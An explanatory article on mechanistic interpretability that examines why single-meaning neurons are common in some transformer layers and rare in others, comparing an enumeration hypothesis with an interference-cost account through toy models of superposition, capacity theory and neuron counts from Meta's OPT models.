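# Why single-neuron features are common in some layers of a neural network and rare in others

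## Neurons, layers and features that share neurons

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. A neuron is, roughly, one entry in such a list. After training, some neurons are active for one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image network or French text in a language model. Many others are active for several unrelated things. Neurons with one meaning are common in some layers and rare in others, and the reason is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers can study and intervene on a neuron with one meaning directly, but where meanings are mixed they need other tools, which have their own faults.

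### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. At the first layer this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token that could come next. In between, each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written. (Depth here means a layer's position between input and output, as a fraction of the whole when the models differ in size.)

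A transformer block has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the position holding "York" can receive the information that the previous token was "New". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which some papers call "feed-forward" or FFN, then processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a much wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The neurons are the entries of the wide layer immediately after the nonlinear function. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 239,616 of them, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

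Write $h$ for the residual stream at one position. Neuron $i$ then has the activation

$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big), \quad \text{and it adds } a_i v_i \text{ to the stream.}$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the stream to a standard size, $w_i$ contains the neuron's reading weights, $b_i$ sets its threshold, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron writes. So the neuron compares the stream with the pattern in $w_i$ and adds $v_i$ to the stream when the match is good enough to pass the threshold.

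The choice of $\sigma$ affects what "active" means. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron below its threshold has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the stream. GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so it has no sharp line between active and inactive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the gated neurons used in newer model families such as Llama and OLMo. A gated neuron reads the stream with two sets of weights, passes one result through a smooth function called Swish, and multiplies it by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and in principle each sign could have a different meaning.

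### Why neurons might mean anything at all

There is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean something, because every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix. If the whole stream is rotated and those matrices are rotated to compensate, the network computes the same function (normalisation aside), although every coordinate has changed. So any direction in the stream is as likely to be meaningful as an axis.

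An MLP layer is different because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have incoming values $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the incoming pair by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. The result depends on the axes along which $\sigma$ acts, and a layer with such axes is said to have a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

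The contrast between stream and neurons is less clean in large transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to twenty times larger than any other. This shouldn't happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their streams no longer had special axes. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis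 in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. The alignment in the stream seems to be a side effect of training that isn't needed for performance.

### Features, and how they come to share neurons

A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the network represents, such as the text being in French, a word being a verb, or a closing bracket being due. The field has never agreed on a much more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) loosely defined a feature as an interpretable property of the input that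 most humans would recognise. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must change the related behaviour.

The looseness matters when counting neurons. A monosemantic neuron activates for only one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. But a neuron that activates only on the word "die" in German text could be described as responding to one feature or to a combination of a word and a language. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example, an image neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. We can't quite rule out a deep similarity between paws and cars, but it seems more likely that the network has put unrelated features together.

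A dedicated neuron is a monosemantic neuron that carries most of what its layer represents about its feature. For example, if fifty neurons are each weakly active on French text and on nothing else, all fifty are monosemantic but none is dedicated.

A representation is distributed when a network needs a pattern over several neurons to express one thing. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that this old term covers two different strategies, and illustrates them with the sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes. If each combination has its own neuron, nothing is distributed. With one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight neurons are enough. A red square activates "red" and "square", and every neuron is still monosemantic. Olah calls this composition. A network could also number the sixteen combinations arbitrarily in binary and use only four neurons,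 each active for eight combinations that have nothing in common. This is superposition at its maximum. A later layer can find everything red by reading one neuron of the eight-neuron code, but no weighted sum of the four binary neurons will pick out most of the colours, and the binary code cannot represent two objects at once.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A layer can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons if some overlap is acceptable. This overlap causes errors called interference. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with A along $(1, 0)$, B along $(0, 1)$ and C along $(0.7, 0.7)$. When only C is present, a later layer that reads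 A from the first neuron gets 0.7 instead of 0. This error is rare if C is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

Both neurons in that example are polysemantic, as they have to be when three features share two places. The inference doesn't run the other way. Let $x$ and $y$ be two unrelated features, each between 0 and 1, and let a layer have two neurons:

$$n_1 = x + y, \qquad n_2 = x - y + 1.$$

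Neither value is ever negative, so ReLU doesn't change them. The first neuron is active for $x$ and for $y$, so anyone who examined it would call it polysemantic. But the layer has two dimensions for its two features, which just don't align with individual neurons. A later layer can recover both features without error: $x = (n_1 + n_2 - 1)/2$ and $y = (n_1 - n_2 + 1)/2$.

Neurons that respond to several features can be useful to a network. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the natural way for a small ReLU network to multiply two numbers is to approximate $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtract, which requires neurons that respond to sums and differences. The same post says that this kind of arithmetic doesn't explain well why some neurons respond strongly to unrelated things, and that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity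 seen in practice. Still, Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The number of polysemantic neurons in a layer is therefore fairly indirect evidence about superposition there.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

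Researchers often use probes to find where a network represents a feature. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that they train on a layer's activations to predict a labelled property of the input, such as whether a passage is French. A sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so a high score at $k = 1$ suggests that a single neuron represents the feature.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers commonly interpret each direction as a feature, whether or not it lines up with any neuron.

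Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average and measures how the output changes. A probe can only show that information is present, whereas ablation tests whether the rest of the network depends on it.

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to be poor units of analysis, and for a few years much of the field moved away from neurons, perhaps prematurely. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This doesn't mean that each of those neurons is monosemantic, but it does mean that neurons are still worth studying.

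### A rough map of depth

Layers at different depths have different functions, and most discussion of where readable neurons occur is based on a rough division of the layers into three stages. Elhage and colleagues proposed this division in *Softmax Linear Units*, after browsing the neurons of language models with 16 to 64 layers and an activation function designed to make neurons easier to read.

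Elhage and colleagues suggested that early layers make up for the odd ways tokenisers often split text, which they called "de-tokenization". Many early neurons respond when the pieces of a word or phrase come together. One is active on "ing" when the previous token was "Trend". Others separate uses of the same token. The team found three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none was active on the English word. Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract content. One was active on numbers that counted people and not on other numbers. Late layers turn words back into tokens for output, which the team called "re-tokenization". A neuron in the last layer was active on the token "st" and raised the probability of "rag", a step in spelling out "stragglers". The team described the whole account as very preliminary, and it rested on examples they had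 picked by hand.

This three-stage account has held up reasonably well since. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped whole layers in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Removing the first layer severely damaged performance, while removing any one of the middle layers did little harm. They also found that early attention concentrates on the last few tokens, as one would expect if those layers assemble words. They split the late stage in two, which makes four stages in total. Many components first push jointly towards a prediction over a long stretch of layers, and the final layers then sharpen it by suppressing the wrong candidates. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

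The newest support comes from much larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, estimated which words each layer's residual stream disposes the model to say, now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise for the first third of the layers. A long middle band carried abstract content that persisted from token to token, and in the last few layers the readings switched to the next token. The noise in the first third could mean only that the method fails there, but a separate test that didn't use this method found a change at about the same depth. When the researchers fed in a blend of two country names, activations in the early layers tracked the mixture smoothly, while from the start of the middle band they snapped to one country or the other.

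The three stages describe what is typical at a given depth for the average token, but even early layers work on the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that these layers already push frequent tokens to the top of the predictions as a statistical guess, which later layers revise. Easy predictions such as function words settle early, while content words and recalled facts take more layers.

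### The disagreement

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) argued from Meta's OPT models that dedicated neurons should be more common in early layers. The shallow patterns these layers represent, such as particular tokens and n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens), are not very numerous and "potentially, enumerable", so a model can reserve neurons for some of them. The fine-grained meanings in higher layers far outnumber the available neurons, so few can have one to themselves. Stated generally, this is the enumeration hypothesis: features get dedicated neurons in layers where the set of possible features is small relative to the number of neurons, and share neurons elsewhere. In the same year, Gurnee and colleagues reported something close to the reverse in the Pythia models. Early layers packed n-grams into shared, polysemantic neurons, and the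 neurons that seemed dedicated were mostly in the middle layers, where they represented broad facts about the context, such as that the text is Python code.

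## When theory predicts a feature gets its own neuron

Gurnee and colleagues explained their pattern by interference. On this view, a feature gets its own neuron when sharing one would hurt the network more than reserving one would, however many features there are. This interference account is the main alternative to the enumeration hypothesis. Its reasoning comes mostly from toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial data. Researchers choose the features in that data, so they know exactly what there is to represent. Nobody can list a language model's features in the same way, so it's unclear how far the toy-model results apply.

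### Dedicated, shared or dropped

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a list of $n$ numbers after squeezing it through only $m$ dimensions. Each number $x_i$ is one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

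The $i$-th column of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and $b$ adds a bias to each reading. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The importance $I_i$ stands in for how much a real network's predictions would improve if it represented feature $i$ accurately.

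Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second term, interference, rises as directions overlap. In this linear version, there is never a benefit to representing more features than there are dimensions, so the $m$ most important features get one dimension each and the rest are not represented. With a ReLU, representing more features can help because some of the interference is removed. If one feature is active and another feature's direction points away from it, the reading for the other feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors.

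How five features were represented in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the two most important ones each got their own dimension. When features were zero 80% of the time, four of them shared the two dimensions in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth was still not represented. When features were zero 90% of the time, all five were represented, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

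A feature can therefore end up with a dedicated dimension, a shared one or none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features have one dimension between them. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). Sharing the dimension means representing the first feature as $+1$ and the second as $-1$. A ReLU then recovers both exactly unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both read as off, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the first feature has the dimension to itself and the network always outputs 0 for the second, the error is $p$. For $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

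Whether the first feature gets its own dimension also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose an error in the second feature counts only $I$ times as much as an error in the first. Dropping the second feature now gives a loss of $Ip$, and sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$, so the first feature should keep the dimension to itself only if $I < p/(1-p)$. The rarer the features are, the larger the difference in importance must be. The first must be at least three times as important as the second when both are on a quarter of the time, and about a hundred times as important when both are on 1% of the time.

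Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. The location of those boundaries is less certain, because Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the experiments and found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions. This matters because most language models don't use plain ReLU.

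### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the problem as one of dividing up a budget. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has. It equals 1 if $W_i$ is at right angles to every other direction and falls as others overlap it. Two features that point in opposite directions have ½ each. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$, the first two have a capacity of 0.67 and the third 0.49. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

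The best division follows a rule from economics. The marginal benefit of capacity must be the same, $\lambda$, for every feature with a fractional share. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above $\lambda$ when it has a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below $\lambda$ even when it has none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its inputs, with independent features of mean zero and variance one. If $v$ is a feature's importance and $k$ is the average of its fourth power (its kurtosis), then for $k > 3$:

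- the network drops the feature if $v < 2\lambda/(k-1)$;
- the feature shares dimensions if $v$ is between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$;
- it gets a full dimension if $v > \lambda$.

Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability $p$, and its active values have a fixed size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, its kurtosis is $1/p$. At $p = 0.01$ the kurtosis is 100, and features share dimensions over a fiftyfold range of importance. At $p = 1/3$ the kurtosis is 3 and this range disappears, so every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

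This theory predicts when a feature gets its own dimension, which may not line up with a single neuron. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a feature can have a capacity of 1 while its direction spans many neurons.

### From dimensions to neurons

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer to give it a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented exactly one feature when features were active at least half the time. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. At 8% and below, every neuron was polysemantic.

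That network only had to copy its input, so it didn't really need the hidden ReLU, and training tended to work around it. The team therefore trained a second network on a task that does need one, computing the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, and the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With 100 features and 40 neurons, this solution covers only 20 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

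In between, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons appeared in the same layer, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at what activates such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning.

The team traced how some of the sharing worked. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b/2)$ and writes to the outputs for $a$ and $b$ with weights ½ and 2. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the output for $a$ is correctly 1, but the output for $b$ is 4 instead of 0. If $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, the output for $b$ is correctly 1, and the output for $a$ is off by only ¼. Almost all the interference falls on $b$, where a second neuron can cancel it. That neuron pushes the output for $b$ far below zero whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative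 value to zero.

Features can also share a neuron when sharing has no benefit, which is called incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues studied it in networks with neurons to spare. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. As a rough estimate, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 8,192 neurons at random, about 61 pairs of features would share a neuron, although seven-eighths of the layer would be unused. Twice as many features would give about four times as many pairs. Even a layer with a small set of features should therefore have some polysemantic neurons, and crowded layers should have more, whether or not sharing reduces the loss.

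### Two kinds of interference

Whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on which features occur together, as well as on how many features there are and how sparse they are. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, when only one of two overlapping features is present, from simultaneous interference, when both are.

Suppose two features A and B are each either on or off, and their directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5. A later neuron that detects A receives 0.5 when only B is on, 1 when only A is on, and 1.5 when both are. It should output 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting 0.5, applying ReLU and doubling the result gives 0, 1 and 2. The threshold removes the interference when only one feature is on, but when both are on, A appears at double strength. A single ReLU or GeLU can't easily give the same output for 1 and 1.5 and a different output for 0.5.

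Simultaneous interference is harder to handle than alternating interference, but it is also rarer. If A and B are independent and each occurs with probability 0.01, the probability that exactly one is present, so that interference is alternating, is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$. The probability that both are present, so that interference is simultaneous, is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. If each feature occurs with probability 0.001, these figures fall to about 0.002 and 0.000001. The benefit of representing a feature also falls in proportion to how often it occurs. As features become rarer, alternating interference therefore falls at about the same rate as the benefit, while simultaneous interference falls much faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share neurons.

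If the two features exclude each other, the probabilities are 0.02 and exactly zero. N-grams are an example, since only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same one. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there were enough dimensions.

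Features also share neurons more easily when they are simply on or off. If A can take any value, a weak A looks the same as the overlap from a strong B, and no threshold separates them. An n-gram is on or off, and its two tokens are easy to detect, so there is a wide gap between present and absent. Whether a text is in French is also a yes-or-no question in principle, but a model has to combine many small clues to answer it, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may treat the result as a matter of degree. That would make it harder for the feature to share neurons.

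### Packing exclusive features around a circle

Exclusive on-off features can share space to an extreme degree. Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealised construction that fits any number $n$ of them into two dimensions. Place the features at equal angles around a circle of radius $\alpha$, so that

$$w_i = \alpha\,\big(\cos(2\pi i/n),\ \sin(2\pi i/n)\big).$$

When feature $i$ is present, the two dimensions hold $w_i$. To read feature $j$, take the dot product with $w_j$, add a bias $b$ and apply ReLU. The value before the ReLU is

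$$\alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n}\right) + b.$$

This should be 1 when $j = i$, which requires $\alpha^2 + b = 1$. It should be zero or less for every other feature. The closest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to exclude, and they come out at exactly zero if $b = -\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$. Putting the two conditions together gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/n)}.$$

| | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
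|---|---|---|
| Length of each weight vector, $\alpha$ | 2.29 | 22.5 |
| Dot product with the feature that is present | 5.24 | 506.8 |
| Dot product with its nearest neighbour | 4.24 | 505.8 |
| Bias, $b$ | −4.24 | −505.8 |

Neighbouring features point in nearly the same direction, so the weights have to be large to increase the small difference between them to a full unit. The bias then has to be strongly negative to remove what the neighbours have in common. For large $n$, the size of the required bias grows with the square of $n$.

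However, this code is fragile. With 100 features, shrinking the stored vector by 0.2% reduces the correct reading from 1 to zero. The code also fails when two features are present at once. With ten features, two on opposite sides of the circle cancel, and every reading is zero. Two neighbours together each read 5.24 instead of 1, and the next feature on either side reads 1.62 although it is absent.

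Large input weights with strongly negative biases are therefore a possible sign of superposition, so Gurnee and colleagues measured both in each layer of the Pythia models. This evidence is only suggestive, because other mechanisms could produce similar weights. The construction also has one output neuron for every feature, so the crowding is in the two dimensions that the neurons read from.

### Computing features takes more room than storing them

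The circle stores features that something else has already detected. The residual stream does the same when it carries more features than it has dimensions. MLP neurons have the harder task of producing new features, such as one indicating that "security" follows "social". A layer computes in superposition when it produces more new features than it has neurons.

The number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons if few features are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that the number it can compute is far more limited for a broad class of tasks. One such task is computing a list of logical ANDs, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both true. Detecting a two-token phrase is an AND of this kind.

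Their argument is based on counting bits. There are so many possible lists of $m'$ ANDs that specifying one takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, which a network has to store in its weights. A few layers of $n$ neurons have on the order of $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n^2$ must be at least on the order of $m' \log m'$, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to this limit. For a layer of 8,192 neurons, the formula gives about 5 million features, or some 600 per neuron, but this is only a guide to scale because the formula leaves out an unknown constant.

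Another 2024 result, by Hänni and colleagues, gives a lower figure for what a layer can do repeatedly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises it as a guarantee that networks of width $d$ can imitate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{3/2}$, or roughly 740,000 for 8,192 neurons if we ignore logarithmic factors. It attributes Adler and Shavit's higher figure to cleaning up the signal with a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that the exactness of the readings can't alone explain the gap, because the theorems cover different tasks. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must handle any list, so one particular list with a regular structure could need far fewer neurons.

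The bias also matters a great deal here. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyzes how many features a layer of fixed width can handle when it detects combinations of them. If a layer can handle $m$ features with a better choice of bias, it can handle only $m^{1/4}$ with a bias at the midpoint, so 100 million features would drop to 100.

None of this shows that ordinary training produces such solutions, and the evidence from small networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about one such network. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 separate features. The network did better than one that computed ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignored the rest, which suggested that its neurons were jointly computing the features. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the training target. When they removed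 the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

Later that year Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, features shared neurons. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. The choice of loss alone determined whether neurons were dedicated or shared. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the experiment doesn't settle whether their neurons should be dedicated or shared.

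Hänni and colleagues also showed that layers with suitable random weights contain readable versions of every pairwise AND, so a probe could find one even in an untrained layer.

### What the two accounts predict

Pythia 1B, one of the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 MLP layers. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about six tokens for every neuron in a layer. It also allows 50,000² = 2.5 billion token pairs, or about 305,000 per neuron. Most of those pairs are nonsense, but far more than 8,192 of them probably occur regularly in text.

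| Feature | Enumeration hypothesis | Interference-cost account |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | Dedicated neurons in early layers, at least for common tokens | Mostly shared, with possible exceptions for the commonest |
| N-grams | Dedicated if only common ones count, shared if all do | Shared |
| Language of a text | Dedicated if languages count as a small set of their own | Dedicated |
| Rare abstract concepts | Shared | Shared |

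Single tokens fit the enumeration hypothesis slightly awkwardly, since there are more of them than neurons in the layer, but the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues gives it some support. Suppose $N$ features compete for $D$ dimensions and all but one are equally important. If the exception is at least $(N-1)/(D-1)$ times as important as each of the others, it is guaranteed a full dimension, however sparse the features are. For tokens in Pythia 1B, this threshold is about 6. Word frequencies vary by much more than this, so if importance roughly follows frequency, many common tokens exceed the threshold. The threshold is lower for smaller sets of features, and for token pairs it is about 305,000.

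But the model assumes that features are independent, whereas only one token can occur at each position. If features get their own neurons to avoid interference, tokens can share neurons with little penalty, however many tokens there are. There may also be little reason to dedicate a neuron to detecting a token, because the residual stream already contains the token's identity at the first layer.

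The accounts disagree most clearly about n-grams, although we must first specify which n-grams the enumeration hypothesis covers. If early layers reserve neurons for common n-grams, as Voita and colleagues suggested, many early neurons should each respond to one phrase or a few closely related ones. The interference account predicts early neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases, because n-grams are mutually exclusive, either present or absent, and individually rare.

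On the interference-cost account, a language feature is the strongest candidate for a dedicated neuron. Suppose a tenth of all text is French and another feature occurs on 1% of tokens, whatever the language. The two coincide on 0.1% of tokens, ten times as often as two independent features that each occur on 1%. The French feature is also useful on nearly every token of a French text, so errors in it do a lot of harm, and it may vary in strength rather than being simply on or off.

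However, the same reasoning would let French prose and Go code share a neuron, because they exclude each other almost as strictly as two n-grams do. Gurnee and colleagues accept that such sharing is possible, giving the example of neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. They also note that the toy models are less clear about important features that are simply on or off. The prediction of a dedicated neuron for French therefore depends on the feature being important and varying by degree, and nobody has measured either independently.

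What the enumeration hypothesis predicts for languages depends on which features we count. Only a few dozen languages appear often in a model's training data. But the hypothesis is about all the features in a layer, and if the middle layers also represent a vast number of fine-grained meanings, it gives no reason to expect languages to get their own neurons there. Widespread language neurons in the middle layers would then count against the hypothesis, unless we apply it to each kind of feature separately. We can't use rare abstract concepts to decide between the accounts, because there are many of them and each is rare.

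Elhage and colleagues expected polysemanticity to depend on how rare a layer's features are, and the toy models don't tie readable neurons to any particular depth. In an image network, features become rarer with depth, from edges to floppy ears, so neurons should become more polysemantic. In a language model, the first MLP layer may already have to distinguish the German "die" from the Dutch one. Such features are very rare, so the same theory predicts heavy sharing of neurons even in that layer.

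## Counting the inputs that activate each neuron

We can check the predictions about tokens and n-grams by recording which inputs activate each neuron. Voita and colleagues did this for Meta's OPT models in the study behind the enumeration hypothesis, which they posted in 2023 and published in 2024. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each one is either active or exactly zero, and we can count activations without choosing a threshold.

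### Dead neurons in the first half

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that share a tokeniser, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a mostly English training corpus of 180 billion tokens. Voita and colleagues studied the sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The vocabulary stays the same over this range, while the number of neurons grows 64-fold. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that each MLP layer in the 66B model has 36,864 neurons. That is as many as all 12 layers of the smallest model combined, and the 66B model has 64 such layers.

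Voita and colleagues ran the models on over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and code. To look for dead neurons, which they defined as neurons that were zero on every token tested, they added more of this material along with parliamentary proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange posts, for a total of over 20 million tokens.

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they were never active. Essentially all of the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons were active less often. Live neurons were active least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

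### How to identify a token detector

A token detector is a neuron that is active if and only if the current token is one of a small group, whatever came before it. Voita and colleagues looked for them in three steps:

1. Keep a neuron if between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of the tokens that activate it, keep those on which it is active at least 95% of the time.
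3. Call the neuron a token detector if the tokens that remain account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, 600 of them on "weather", 380 on "Weather" and 20 on other tokens. It passes the first step because two tokens account for 98% of its activations. If "weather" occurs 610 times in the data and "Weather" 390 times, the neuron is active on 98% and 97% of these occurrences, so it also passes the other two steps. A neuron that was active on "weather" only after "severe" would pass the first step but fail the second.

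The test excludes neurons that respond to a word only in a particular context, such as "security" after "social", although these could have a single clear meaning. It also doesn't require the tokens in a group to have anything in common, so a neuron for five unrelated words would pass. In practice, most groups were variants of one word. One neuron in the 66B model detected eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself", and presumably passed because the most common few accounted for 95% of its activations.

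The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors. No layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it had not. In smaller models, the number of detectors rose with depth and then fell, while models with 13 billion parameters or more had many from the first layer.

The identity of the current token is already in the residual stream, so Voita and colleagues examined why a model would also have neurons that detect it. They multiplied the vector that each detector writes by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for the next token. The neuron for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the detectors wrote a vector that pointed away from the tokens that activated them. Detectors may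 therefore help remove the current token from the stream as the model prepares to predict the next one. This evidence comes from the weights alone, and later layers could change the effect.

### From the counts to the enumeration hypothesis

Voita and colleagues explained the counts by the ratio of concepts to neurons. They thought this ratio was low enough in early layers to leave some neurons unused and high enough in later layers to keep every neuron in use. A larger model has more neurons for the same vocabulary, so it should have more detectors and more dead neurons. The larger models did have more of both, which is the best support for this explanation. However, the models differed in more than size, since Zhang and colleagues also lowered the peak learning rate from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.00008 for the 66B one.

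Token detectors are rare even in the 66B model. It has 64 × 36,864 = 2,359,296 neurons, and the 5,351 detectors are 0.23% of them. In the first half of the layers, the share is 0.45%. Even if 70% of the neurons in each of those layers were dead, detectors would be only 1.5% of the live ones. The counts show that some neurons appear to be dedicated to tokens, but they don't show what almost all the other live neurons in the early layers do.

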